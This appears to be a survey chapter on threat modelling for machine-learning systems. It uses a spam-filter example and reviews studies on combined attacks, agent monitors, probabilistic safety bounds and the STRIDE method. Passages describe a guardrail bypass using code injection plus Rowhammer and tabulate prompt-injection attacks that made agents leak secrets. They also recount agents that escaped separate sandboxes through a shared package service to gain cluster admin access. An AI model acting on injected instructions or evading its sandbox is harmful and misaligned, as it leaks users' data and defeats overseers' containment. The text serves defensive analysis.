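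On ordinary files, the configuration that was fastest to train caught about 96% of malware, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. It did badly under attack for two reasons. A malicious file that the static model misclassified could skip the emulator. The dynamic model was also trained on only 3,373 reports, compared with 67,611 in the standard configuration, and stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. Smaller cuts in training time reduced average detection under attack by less than 10%.

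Ponte and colleagues conclude that the system's robustness is not the sum of its levels' robustness. Testing a level on its own can underestimate security, because an earlier level may disrupt the attack before it reaches that level. It can also overestimate security, because an attacker can concentrate on the files that evade every level. Even failed attacks slowed the system, since each file that got past the first two levels required eight seconds of emulation. Evasion at one level can therefore cause denial of service at the next, though a STRIDE table would list the two threats separately.

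The real systems would probably do worse than these tests suggest, because the attackers prepared their files against the first two levels and never tried to fool the emulator directly or optimise against the complete detector. The study also leaves out poisoning, so it shows how fixed parts interact but not how they change each other over time.

### Combining weaknesses

The malware attackers could act only through the files they submitted, whereas *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) combines attacks on models with ordinary software flaws and hardware faults. In its main demonstration, one component rewrites users' requests to remove suspicious wording, and a second model, the guardrail, blocks unsafe content. The researchers used a code injection flaw to bypass the rewriting, then altered the guardrail's decision with Rowhammer, a technique that changes bits in memory by repeatedly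 accessing nearby cells. As a result, a harmful request reached the main model exactly as the attacker had written it.

A good component list would include both weaknesses, probably with different owners. Each owner could reasonably give its own weakness a low priority by assuming that the other component works. The owner of the rewriting step would expect the guardrail to catch anything that escaped rewriting, and the guardrail's owner would expect rewriting to ruin most attacks before they reached the guardrail.

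The Cascade framework starts from a description of the pipeline, the attacker's goal and the attacker's access, then searches a collection of known weaknesses for a combination that achieves the goal. This resembles the Intel comparison of capabilities with known attacks, but Cascade also assigns weaknesses to stages of an attack, so an analyst can assemble a sequence. The attacker's access can grow during the sequence, for instance when a remote user breaks into a database and gains control of its entries. Because Cascade relies on known weaknesses, it can find new combinations of them more easily than it can find new weaknesses.

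### Combining attackers

The weaknesses may also be available to different attackers. In their study of collusion, Duddu and colleagues describe each attacker in seven parts, and the table gives these parts for the spammer.

| Part | What it records | The spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | the attack it wants to carry out | evasion and poisoning |
| Role | its place in the pipeline | user and source of training data |
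| Capability | whether it only observes or also breaks the rules | breaks the rules |
| Optimisation | whether it adapts to earlier results | adapts |
| Knowledge of the model | from no access to full access | sees decisions only |
| Interaction | how many queries it can make | a limited number |
| Knowledge of the data | how far its own data overlap with the training data | partly, through its own messages |

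Duddu and colleagues say that this notation makes it possible to define an operation that combines two attackers, but they do not define one. Pooling the two attackers' entries would not be enough. If the spammer worked with a dishonest employee, the pooled entries would show that together they can click "not spam" and read the filter's parameters, but not that the clicks change those parameters.

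The researchers instead predict which combinations will work by comparing what one attack produces with what another needs. For example, someone who copies a model gains a good substitute on which to practise other attacks. If one attack makes the other harder, they predict that collusion will not help. They tested five combinations that earlier work had not covered, each on two image datasets.

| Help from the first attacker | What the second attacker does | Result alone | Result with help |
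|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model | Works out which of two close proportions of a group the training data contained | 70% and 55% correct | 98–99% and 92–93% |
| Reconstructed training images | Works out which of two very different proportions the data contained | 60–63% correct | 71–88% |
| Reconstructed training images | Infers a person's sex or race | 0.69 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance | 0.74 and 0.67 |
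| Reconstructed training images | Identifies which images were in the training data | 1.5% and 2.5% found | at best 3.5% and 2.8% |
| A poisoned model | Copies the model | copy agrees with the original on 90% and 67% of images | 84% and 40% |

Four combinations were stronger than the second attack alone, and poisoning made copying less effective, as predicted. The gains from a copied model were large. On one set of images, the second attacker went from little better than guessing to being right more than 90% of the time. The gains in identifying training images were too small to matter much in practice.

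The poisoning result is harder to interpret. On the more difficult set of images, poisoning also cut the original model's accuracy from 62% to 34%, so there was much less worth copying. It is unclear how severe the attack was, because the experiment's description gives poisoning rates of 0.05% to 0.2%, while the results give 5% to 20%.

For more than two attackers, Duddu and colleagues suggest checking each pair in turn. This assumes that the findings for pairs can be combined into a finding for the whole group. Their results give some reason to doubt this, since reconstructed images helped identify training data when they replaced half of the attacker's own images but helped less when they replaced three quarters. A chain of pairwise checks therefore cannot record the first attacker's success as simply "yes" or "no".

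### When the harm happens outside the system

An analysis of all the parts can still miss a threat if the diagram ends before the harm occurs. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (Yajima, Oka and Okubo, 2026) lists 32 risks of software that judges whether claims on social media are true. Seventeen concern normal use and fifteen concern attacks. The paper uses a fault tree, a diagram of which events can cause which others, to connect three stages: risk factors, hazardous situations and harms. For example, a language model's error might lead to a wrong verdict, which a user then posts, spreading a false claim.

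One scenario combines probing with randomness. An attacker rewords a false claim until the system happens to call it true, then posts the verdict as an endorsement. The attacker needs only one success and doesn't have to break into any system.

Yajima and colleagues compared their list with STRIDE on DEFAME, an open-source system that uses a language model to plan searches, gather evidence and judge a claim. With STRIDE, they found every threat type except repudiation at every component and boundary other than the users. With their own list, they also found defamation and the spread of false claims, which STRIDE had missed. They recommend using both methods because their list deliberately leaves out general security threats, such as someone altering a verdict and posting it.

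Analysts are bound to find more fact-checking harms with a list written for fact-checking than with a general checklist, and the same people carried out both analyses. The changes they had to make to the diagram are more informative. Most of the harms fell on users and third parties, and a diagram that ended with the verdict would have had no place for them, so the group had to add social media and the people whom posts might injure.

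The three stages follow an accident from cause to harm, but an error in DEFAME passes through planning, searching, summarising and judging, and the fault tree does not show how likely it is to persist through each step. The group leaves the size of each risk to future work, partly because the likelihood depends on how each system is built.

### Fixed rules around an untrusted model

It may be unnecessary to predict how all the parts will behave together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and elsewhere, argues that an AI agent's model should get no more trust than an operating system gives an unknown program. A reference monitor, which is ordinary software outside the model, checks every attempt to open a file, run a command, use the network or change stored data, and blocks any action the policy forbids.

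This is the best response to the evidence above because the monitor's guarantee assumes nothing about the model. It holds even if an attacker has poisoned the model or spent months probing it, and even if the model's output is random. As long as the monitor works correctly, tightening the policy also never permits an action that was previously forbidden. Training a model to resist one attack doesn't guarantee that it will resist other attacks as well as it did before.

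The researchers base the approach on five established principles:

- Least privilege: each part gets only the permissions its task requires.
- Tamper resistance: attackers cannot alter the monitor, the policy or anything else that the guarantee relies on.
- Complete mediation: every request goes through the monitor, with no way round it.
- Secure information flow: sensitive data cannot reach places the policy forbids, even indirectly.
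- Allowance for human error: the design expects users to approve the wrong things and administrators to make mistakes.

They then matched eleven attacks on real products to the principles that each one violated.

| Product or attack | What happened | Principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | A message with hidden instructions made the assistant put private data in a link | least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
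| Devin (exposed ports) | A website made the coding agent publish its files on the internet | least privilege, information flow |
| ChatGPT's memory | A document planted an instruction that sent later conversations to the attacker | tamper resistance, information flow |
| Amp | The coding agent could be made to run arbitrary commands | tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to a script that stole a user's login token | complete mediation, information flow |
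| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output contained control codes that the user's terminal obeyed | complete mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator | Injected instructions misled the agent | information flow, human error |
| Devin (secrets) | Injected instructions made the coding agent leak secrets | least privilege, information flow |
| Cursor | A ticket in a project-tracking system made the code editor leak credentials | least privilege, information flow |
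| Claude Code | Instructions in a code file made the agent send out secret keys with a network command that needed no approval | least privilege, information flow |
| AI ClickFix | A web page got an agent to paste a malicious command into a terminal | least privilege, information flow, human error |

The paper's longer descriptions add least privilege to the ChatGPT memory case, and tamper resistance and complete mediation to the Cursor case. All eleven attacks involve information flow, which is less surprising because ten of them appeared on one security blog, Embrace the Red, which the paper also lists as an author affiliation. The researchers matched principles to the attacks afterwards, and did not build the defences and repeat the attacks. The table makes it plausible that boundary rules would have stopped these attacks, but it cannot show what share of all attacks they would stop.

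Writing the policy is also difficult, because a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" has to define "sensitive" precisely enough for software to check. It is also hard for a monitor to track where information came from, because a language model mixes everything it reads. The safe course is to label the model's output with all its sources, but soon everything carries every label and the labels are useless. Using a second language model as the monitor would bring back the unpredictability that the approach was supposed to avoid. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats these as open research problems.

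The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a hard test for the approach. OpenAI ran its agents in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but the sandboxes shared a service for fetching software packages. The agents used it to exchange messages and make outside requests. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The researchers see this as a failure to apply the principles throughout the system, because the package service let the agents bypass the monitor and communicate between runs that were supposed to be separate.

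That is a reasonable diagnosis, but it raises the problem of composition again. Restricting each sandbox's direct connections did little once all the sandboxes shared a service that could make requests for them. Knowing that no action can avoid the monitor requires finding every indirect path, and therefore analysing the whole system.

### Testing boundary rules on the mail filter

The mail provider can apply the same idea to its filter and to the assistant that reads mail and opens files for users.

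| Threat | Possible rule | What the rule does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant mails a private file to the spammer | Require the user's approval for any mail sent after the assistant opens a private file | a user who approves without reading |
| An intruder replaces the filter | Load only the latest signed version | false clicks that poison the filter before training signs it |
| An outsider reads the click log | Let only weekly training read it | what the finished filter reveals about its training data |
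| Users miss wanted mail | Always deliver mail from people the user has written to | wanted mail from strangers, and fraud from a friend's hijacked account |
| Fraudulent mail reaches inboxes | Reject mail with a forged sender's address | fraud from a domain the spammer really owns |
| The spammer trains the filter with false clicks | Allow 50 clicks per account per week | many accounts clicking for many weeks |

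The rules work best where the harm requires an action that the service never needs, such as loading an unsigned filter. They work less well against fraud and false clicks. The service exists to deliver mail and learn from clicks, so the rules don't forbid any individual click, delivery or retraining.

A limit per account restricts the spammer only if accounts are hard to get, so a better rule would limit the accumulated result. In the simplified filter from earlier, which accepts mail within a distance r of its centre, the attacker had to move the centre from 0 to 0.3r. The provider could refuse to install any filter whose centre is more than 0.25r from a reference point that staff have fixed at 0. The filter would then never accept anything beyond 1.25r, which keeps out the fraudulent message at 1.3r. This holds regardless of how many accounts the attacker has, how long the attack lasts,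 how the random choices turn out or how fast the filter learns.

A fixed rule can therefore stop harm that builds up through permitted actions, provided that the rule covers the state those actions change. However, the filter can then no longer follow large changes in honest mail. If the average of honest mail gradually moved to 0.5r, the centre would have to stop at 0.25r, and some wanted mail would go to the spam folder. Staff could move the reference point to the filter's current centre once a year, but an attacker with enough influence could then shift the centre by 0.25r in the first year and pass 0.3r in the second.

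A real filter has thousands of parameters or more, and there may be no single distance that determines which messages it accepts. The provider could instead require every new filter to block a fixed set of known frauds and deliver a fixed set of ordinary messages. That rule is easy to enforce, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will block frauds outside the set.

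## Whether a model of a changing system can be accurate enough to use

The rule that kept the filter's centre within 0.25r of a fixed point was easy to justify because the simplified filter's state is a single number. Critics of state-based modelling object that nobody can list all the states of a real filter, so analysts have to merge them into a few. The analysts then estimate the probabilities of moving between these merged states using records of ordinary weeks, when the attacker may have been absent or doing something else. An attacker who learns how the filter works can also change those probabilities on purpose.

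Every threat model simplifies, and a data flow diagram leaves out more than a Markov chain does. A model is accurate enough to use if a provider that relies on it would still make the right decision.

### Reducing a filter to a few symbolic states

The usual way to shrink a model of a system is predicate abstraction. The analyst chooses some statements that are either true or false at any moment, and groups all conditions in which the same statements are true into one symbolic state. With n statements there are at most 2^n symbolic states, and fewer once the analyst removes impossible combinations.

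The simplified filter delivers the fraudulent message once its centre, c, reaches 0.3r. Two statements are enough to reduce the filter to the three states of the earlier Markov chain.

| "c is above 0.1r" | "c is at least 0.3r" | Symbolic state |
|---|---|---|
| false | false | clean |
| true | false | degraded |
| true | true | breached |
| false | true | impossible |

The chain gives every degraded filter the same 10% chance of a breach in the next week, whether its centre is at 0.12r or 0.29r. But if the learning speed is 0.2 and the attacker supplies 30% of the training mail, then by the drift formula the first centre needs six retrainings to pass 0.3r, while the second needs only one.

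A spammer can exploit this by supplying about 22.5% of the training mail, which can hold the centre just below 0.29r for months. In the week before a bulk mailing, the spammer raises the share to 30%, and the next retraining lets the fraudulent message through. The chain puts the risk at 10% in each of those weeks, but the actual risk is close to zero until the last week, when success is close to certain. The chain's estimate is wrong because its probabilities depend only on the current state, and the "degraded" state doesn't include how far the centre has moved.

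The provider could add the statement "c is above 0.25r" and others like it, but ten statements allow up to 1,024 states. A filter that retrains weekly makes 52 moves a year, so observing each state even once would take nearly 20 years.

The choice of statements also depends on which attacks the analyst has in mind. The focused attack on SpamBayes stopped one victim from receiving particular messages, and a filter attacked this way might still count as "clean" under any statement about its overall behaviour.

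### Learning the chain from recorded runs

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses symbolic states to predict when an AI agent will break a safety rule. Before deployment, the software records the agent's runs, reduces each moment to a symbolic state and counts the moves between states. In a household example, 31 of the 184 recorded moves from "in the kitchen, stove off" led to a state with the stove on, which gives that move a probability of about 17%. During use, the software calculates the probability that the agent, starting from its current state, will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

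Plain counting gives a probability of zero to any move that did not occur in the recorded runs. ProbGuard can avoid this by adding one to the count of every move an expert considers possible. If a mail filter had been degraded for 30 weeks without a breach, plain counting would put the weekly chance of a breach at zero. Adding one to the count of each of the three possible moves would put it at 1/33, or about 3%. This estimate is more sensible than zero, but it comes from the decision to add one, not from evidence about spammers.

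The error bound has the form

P(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where p̂ is the probability of staying safe in the learned chain and p is the true probability. Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, so the learned figure should be within ten percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time. For the household agent, this would take between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs.

For driving, the full guarantee was impractical because the car nearly always stayed in the same symbolic state from one moment to the next. A weaker guarantee needed 185 to 1,016 runs but assumed that moves between states were impossible if they were missing from the records. The tests in both domains used only 30 runs per scenario or task, so the guarantee did not apply to the chains Wang and colleagues tested.

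Ten percentage points is also a wide margin. A provider that wanted at most a 5% chance of a breach in a year could not rely on an estimate of 2%, because the true figure might be 12%. Under the paper's formula, narrowing the margin to one point would take roughly ten to a hundred times as many observations.

The driving tests used the Apollo simulator, whose software combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The monitor warned beforehand in all seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. The table summarises the average warning times.

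| Threshold for the probability of staying safe | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False alarms in safe driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

A monitor that always raises the alarm will never miss a collision, so the long warnings at 0.7 are worth little. The results at 0.3 are much better, although a warning of 0.01 seconds is shorter than the 0.1 seconds the monitor took to calculate it. The safe runs came from only six scenarios, so the 0% is weak evidence about driving in general.

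In the household tests, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of its tasks. When the monitor stopped the agent at a threshold of 0.9, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of its tasks. When the monitor instead warned the agent and let it reconsider, unsafe behaviour fell to 14.1% and the agent completed 47.7% of its tasks. Even a chain learned from 30 runs can therefore help decide when to interrupt an agent.

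None of these tests included an attacker, and the monitor does not update its records after deployment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their error bounds cover sampling error but not a poor choice of symbolic states. The spammer who holds the centre near 0.29r would defeat the three-state chain even if the provider had learned the chain from a million weeks of records.

### Bounds that allow for linked failures

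An analyst who has accurate estimates for individual events can still combine them wrongly by assuming that the events are independent. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on risk without this assumption.

In their example, an agent removes private details from one file, merges the result with a second file and sends everything to a supplier. A detector gives the first file a 90% chance of containing private data and the second a 20% chance. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If all these events are independent, the probability of a leak is

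1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.1)(1 − 0.2) = 0.272

But the tool might fail only when the first file contains private data and the second does not. The probability is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30, the highest value consistent with the three estimates. A company that blocks transfers with a risk of 30% or more would allow this one if it assumed independence and block it if it assumed the worst case.

The gap can be much larger if the agent redacts the same file twice, because both passes may miss the same details, just as the two checks on fraudulent mail missed the same messages.

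The exact worst case is slow to calculate because every additional fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs, and they prove that it never understates the worst case. On recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, the approximation caught every run whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit. With the limit at 20%, a simulation that assumed independence caught 60% of such runs on one benchmark and 88% on the other. The approximation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

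However, the correct answers in these tests came from the exact version of the same calculation, and the researchers generated the detector's probabilities and the redaction failure rates at random. The tests are good evidence that the approximation works, but they do not show that its risk figures match how often real agents leak data.

The guarantee also depends on the attacker being unable to invalidate the probabilities. Solko-Breslin and colleagues allow an attacker to know the tools, the policy and the failure rates, and to influence the agent's instructions and data. They assume that the probabilities still hold, either because the tools receive only trusted input or because they are robust to manipulation. They leave testing this assumption outside the scope of their work.

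Suppose an attacker gets the first file converted to a format that the redaction tool cannot read. The tool now fails every time, so the chance of a leak is at least 90%, while the calculation still gives a maximum of 30%. A mail filter always has this weakness, because spammers write the messages it classifies. Its error rate on last month's spam is a poor guide to how it will handle messages written to get past it. The provider could use the method with more confidence for an assistant that handles files outsiders cannot influence.

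Long tasks are also difficult because the upper limit on the risk tends towards 100%. If the assistant combines ten messages that each have a 10% chance of containing private data, the upper limit is already 100%, compared with a risk of 65% if the messages are independent. The provider would then have to block the action or ask the user, and users who get too many requests may approve them without reading them.

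### How much a wrong probability matters

Suppose an adapting attacker doubles the weekly chance that a degraded system in the three-state chain is breached, from 10% to 20%, and the chance that it stays degraded falls from 40% to 30%. A degraded period then ends in a breach two times in seven instead of one in six. The average time to a breach falls from 70 weeks to 40, and the chance of a breach within a year rises from 52% to about 73%.

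If b is the weekly chance of a breach from the degraded state, and the chances of degradation and recovery stay the same, then

average time to breach = 10 + 6/b weeks

The table adds the two defences from the earlier comparison.

| Weekly chance of a breach from degraded | No defence | Recovery raised to 0.80 | Degradation halved to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 130 weeks | 190 weeks | 240 weeks |
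| 0.10 | 70 weeks | 100 weeks | 130 weeks |
| 0.20 | 40 weeks | 55 weeks | 75 weeks |

The forecasts vary by a factor of more than three, but halving degradation is the better defence in every row. The provider can therefore choose between the defences without knowing b, but it does need to know how well each one works. If stricter click limits reduced the weekly chance of degradation only to 0.07, the average time with b at 0.10 would be 96 weeks, and raising recovery would be better.

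Estimating b from experience is slow because the filter is degraded only about one week in seven, so observing 30 degraded weeks would take about four years. If three of those weeks ended in a breach, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 27%. Across that interval, the average time to a breach could range from 33 weeks to more than five years.

A move missing from the model can do more damage than a wrong probability estimate. *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, 2021) studies attackers who can change a chain's probabilities by a limited amount. Some can alter only moves that are already possible, while others can also create new ones. In a simulation of a robot crossing a grid of 25 squares, an attacker who could add moves from five squares cut the robot's chance of reaching its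 goal from above 95% to nearly zero. An attacker limited to altering existing moves from three squares cut it to 85%. The number of squares explains part of the difference, but attackers who could add moves were more effective throughout the paper's tests.

The mail filter's chain has no direct move from clean to breached. Suppose the spammer finds wording that gives a clean filter a 5% weekly chance of a breach, lowering its chance of staying clean from 90% to 85%. The average time to a breach would drop from 70 weeks to 17.5. Adding five percentage points to the chance of the existing move from degraded to breached would reduce the average only to 50 weeks. Records from earlier weeks would not show the new move.

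### Ranges, worst cases and new estimates

Supporters of state-based modelling have answers to these problems, but each has a drawback. The simplest is to give every probability a range. Suppose the mail provider believes that the weekly chance of degradation is between 0.05 and 0.15, of recovery between 0.40 and 0.60, and of a breach from the degraded state between 0.05 and 0.20. The average time to a breach is then between 25 and 280 weeks, and the chance of a breach within a year is between 17% and 89%. These ranges are too wide for planning, but they are enough to reject the filter if the provider requires a yearly chance of at most 5%.

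*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys models that use such ranges. The calculation is a game in which the defender chooses actions and an imaginary opponent, called nature, chooses the worst probabilities the ranges allow. This covers an attacker who adapts, as long as the attacker's effect stays within the ranges. But most standard methods don't allow a move to be possible under some choices of probabilities and impossible under others, so the provider still has to think of the direct move from clean to breached and add it by hand.

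Worst-case calculations stay manageable if the probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in other states. If they are linked across states, the problem is in general NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the model grows. Such links are realistic for the mail filter, since the same hijacked accounts could make both degradation and a breach more likely. Ignoring the links keeps the calculation fast, but the worst case can then include combinations of probabilities that no real attacker could produce, and the provider may pay for protection it does not need.

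The result also depends on what the opponent can see. In one of the survey's examples, the defender's expected reward is 55 if the opponent sees the latest action before choosing and 75 if it does not. The mail provider would have to decide whether spammers can discover a new click limit before choosing that week's clicks.

Even small models can take minutes to solve. Oakley and colleagues needed about a third of a second to search for the worst attack on a chain with 25 states and 5 changeable moves, and nearly five minutes for one with 225 states and 20 changeable moves. Their search improves an attack step by step, so it may stop at a harmful attack that is not the worst one.

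Where possible, the provider should take its ranges from limits it enforces, because records cover only what attackers have done so far. For example, a 20% cap on the attacker's share of training mail limits the simplified filter's drift without relying on an estimate of how spammers usually behave, although the cap has to work against groups of hijacked accounts.

The provider could also estimate the probabilities again after each retraining. This is easy for anything it can measure directly, such as how many messages from a fixed set of frauds the new filter blocks, but it works badly for rare events. If an attacker doubled b to 0.20, there would still be about a 27% chance of a year without a breach, and the provider might conclude from that year's records that the risk had fallen. An attacker could also avoid attacking while the provider was collecting data. Attacking a copy of each new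 filter would produce data faster, but only about the attacks that staff or their software tried, and it would take computing and staff time every week.

### When to reopen a threat model

Diagrams also go out of date, and a missing arrow is as easy to overlook as a missing move in a Markov chain. Suppose the mail provider adds an assistant that can send mail, starts training on clicks from a partner company, and replaces the filter with a language model. The old diagram, with its eight elements and nine flows, has 61 combinations, and none of them covers the partner's clicks or the assistant's outgoing mail.

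An old diagram usually does less harm than an old chain, though. Most of its rows still describe real threats, whereas one wrong probability can change every forecast the chain produces. The diagram also needs revision less often, because routine retraining doesn't change its arrows. The table lists suggested reviews for the provider after each kind of change.

| Change | Component list | Control structure | State-based model |
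|---|---|---|---|
| Routine retraining on the same sources | nothing, unless a test fails | nothing, unless a test fails | check that the new measurements are within the ranges |
| A different kind of model | threats to the model, its training and its outputs | what each controller takes for granted about the model | the symbolic states and all estimates from the old model |
| A new tool or permission | new elements, flows and trust boundaries | new control actions and their unsafe versions | new states and moves |
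| A new source of data or labels | the new flow and who can write to it | whether the feedback is still independent and honest | the attacker's possible share and the drift limit |
| A new click limit, alarm setting or retraining schedule | priorities and responses | entries about timing | the rule of change and every forecast |
| A newly published attack or cheaper accounts | the match between attacks and capabilities, and priorities | scenarios and assumptions about attackers | ranges and missing moves |

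The changes in the last row are the easiest to miss because they happen outside the company. The provider's own change records will not include them, so reviews at fixed intervals are also needed.

Some observations should lead a team to revisit its threat model even if it knows of no change to the system. For a component list, one example is network traffic between two parts that the diagram does not connect. For a control structure, it might be evidence that honest users rarely open their spam folders, if the team had assumed otherwise. For the Markov chain, it would be a breach straight from the clean state, or a pattern in which long-degraded filters are breached more often than newly degraded ones. That pattern would mean that "degraded" combines conditions with different risks, as it did when the spammer held the centre near 0.29r.

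## Which methods find more threats in practice, and at what cost

A provider that reviews its threat model after every change spends staff hours on each review, and it needs some idea of how many threats the review will miss. Researchers have measured the time taken and the threats missed for STRIDE, mostly with students. There are fewer figures for STPA-Sec, and direct comparisons of the two methods are harder to find.

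### Hours, errors and missed threats with STRIDE

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) followed 57 master's students in computer science over three years of a university course. In small teams, the students applied STRIDE to a system for publishing newspapers online. In the third year, the system also included authentication and authorisation, and the students drew much larger diagrams.

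| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Average number of elements in the diagram | 14 | 47 |
| Average hours per team | 25 | 74 |
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Share of applicable threats that the team found | 36% | 31% |

The hourly rate covers only the time the teams spent finding threats. Including write-up time halves the rate for the first two years to 0.9 threats per hour. The mail filter's diagram has 17 elements, close to the average for those years. At the same pace, a team would need about six hours to find the eleven threats in the earlier STRIDE table, and about twelve to find and document them.

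Few of the reported threats were wrong, but the teams overlooked about two thirds of the threats that applied to the system. STRIDE's catalogue breaks each threat type down into more specific threats, and the researchers counted one of these as missed if it applied and the team gave no example of it. The percentages therefore measure how thoroughly the students covered the catalogue. Threats outside it could not count as missed, so a team analysing a learned filter, which may face such threats, might overlook an even larger share.

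The teams also varied widely in how many threats they found. One found 53 applicable threats and missed 2, but also reported 15 wrong ones. Another found 8 and missed 52. Neither hours spent nor diagram size explained the differences. Most students thought the method fairly easy and did not seem to realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more.

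Most of the missed threats involved information disclosure or denial of service, but Scandariato and colleagues did not notice any particular threat in these categories that teams repeatedly missed. If the misses are that scattered, a second team working separately would help considerably. Two teams that each find 36% of the threats would together find about 59% if their misses were independent, but they would spend twice the hours.

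Covering every possible threat would take much longer. The average diagram had 214 of them in the first two years. At the students' pace, one analyst would need up to 7 working days to cover the smallest diagram and up to 26 to cover the largest. The teams avoided this by giving one example of each kind of threat instead of repeating it for every data flow. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute lists this "threat explosion" among STRIDE's disadvantages.

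### Single parts, pairs and priorities

Two experiments had some participants apply STRIDE to each component in isolation and others apply it to pairs of interacting components. The first is reported in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018), and the second in Mbaka and Tuma's *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022). Neither found a significant difference in how many threats participants identified per hour or in how many of those were correct. In the replication, the teams that looked at interactions did slightly better, but this could have been chance. Mbaka and Tuma could not show that the two variants were equivalent either, so it remains unclear whether one is better.

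A pair also covers very little of a pipeline. In the mail filter, a delivery decision passes through seven elements before it affects later decisions: scoring, the mailboxes, the account holders, the click collector, the click log, weekly training and the filter store. An analyst could examine every neighbouring pair in that loop without working out what happens when a false click goes all the way round.

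The priority of the threats a method finds matters as well as their number. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared STRIDE with a variant called eSTRIDE, which concentrates on the critical parts of a system from the start instead of ranking the threats at the end. They ran two case studies with industrial experts. These case studies also appear in Tuma's *Finding security threats that matter*. Both groups found about the same number of threats in a given time, but the eSTRIDE users found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in more detail whether each attack was feasible. The STRIDE users found more threats of medium and low priority and finished early.

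For the mail provider, a list that puts false clicks near the top would be more useful than one with ten extra low-priority rows. However, the eSTRIDE result may apply less well to pipelines with feedback, because the analyst has to judge which parts are critical before studying them, and slow poisoning starts in places that look harmless.

### Whether diagrams help people judge threats

After listing possible threats, a team has to decide which are real. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 98 students in two countries to tell real threats from invented ones. The students rated data flow diagrams as more useful when they also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. The data flow diagrams did not significantly affect how well the students judged the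 threats.

One explanation is that the diagram often lacks the facts needed to reject a threat. In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation*, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) give an example from a related experiment, an invented threat in which an attacker with no account submits code to a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. They classify the threat as false because the project's owner can set rules that protect its code from such changes. A data flow diagram would normally show the project and the path to it but not those rules.

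The students in the 2025 study received a finished list of threats, so the result does not show that the diagrams are useless for finding them. The students' opinions did not match their performance, which makes surveys about a method's usefulness harder to trust.

Mbaka and Tuma designed their experiment to test both data flow diagrams and advice from a language model. One group gets a diagram, one gets access to the model, one gets both, and one gets neither. All four groups judge threats to two systems, and half of the threats are invented. Mbaka and Tuma tried the design on 41 students with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old, and planned to repeat it with professionals. They expected people who trusted the model's first answer to accept more false threats.

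### Three methods for generative AI on one company's system

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tested newer methods on a working product. They searched the research literature in June 2025, found 337 papers, narrowed these down to eight that described suitable methods, and chose three:

- The AI-as-a-Service (AIaaS) framework groups assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats to each group.
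- ADMIn (Attacks on Dataset, Model and Input) lists known attacks on those three targets.
- ThreatFinderAI adds prompts, pretrained models and similar assets to a data flow diagram. Its software then helps the analyst find relevant attacks in public catalogues such as ATLAS.

All three are component-based.

The product belongs to a small or medium-sized company. It reads emails and attachments from customers and writes market reports for them, with help from language models accessed through Microsoft's cloud service. The diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The researchers analysed the four processes that use generative AI and the flows into and out of them. They then checked the results against a list of ten risks to language model applications from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

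| OWASP category | What it means | Which methods identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | text from outside gives the model unwanted instructions | ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI |
| Sensitive information disclosure | the system reveals private data | all three |
| Supply chain | a model or library from another company is unsafe | none |
| Data and model poisoning | an attacker manipulates the data or the model | all three |
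| Improper output handling | another program uses the model's output without checking it | none |
| Excessive agency | the model can do more than its task requires | none |
| System prompt leakage | the model reveals its developers' instructions | none |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | the system stores or searches text insecurely in numerical form | not applicable |
| Misinformation | people rely on false output | none |
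| Unbounded consumption | an attacker makes the system do too much costly work | all three |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each identified the same four of the nine applicable categories, and the AIaaS framework identified three. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues say ThreatFinderAI gave the broadest support, but its advantage over ADMIn was linking those four categories to more parts of the system.

None of these methods would have prompted users to consider excessive agency, the risk in the earlier example of the mail assistant that opens a private file and sends it to a spammer. None of them identified supply chain risks either. These gaps are serious because the company's system, like that assistant, reads mail from outsiders, and it depends on somebody else's model.

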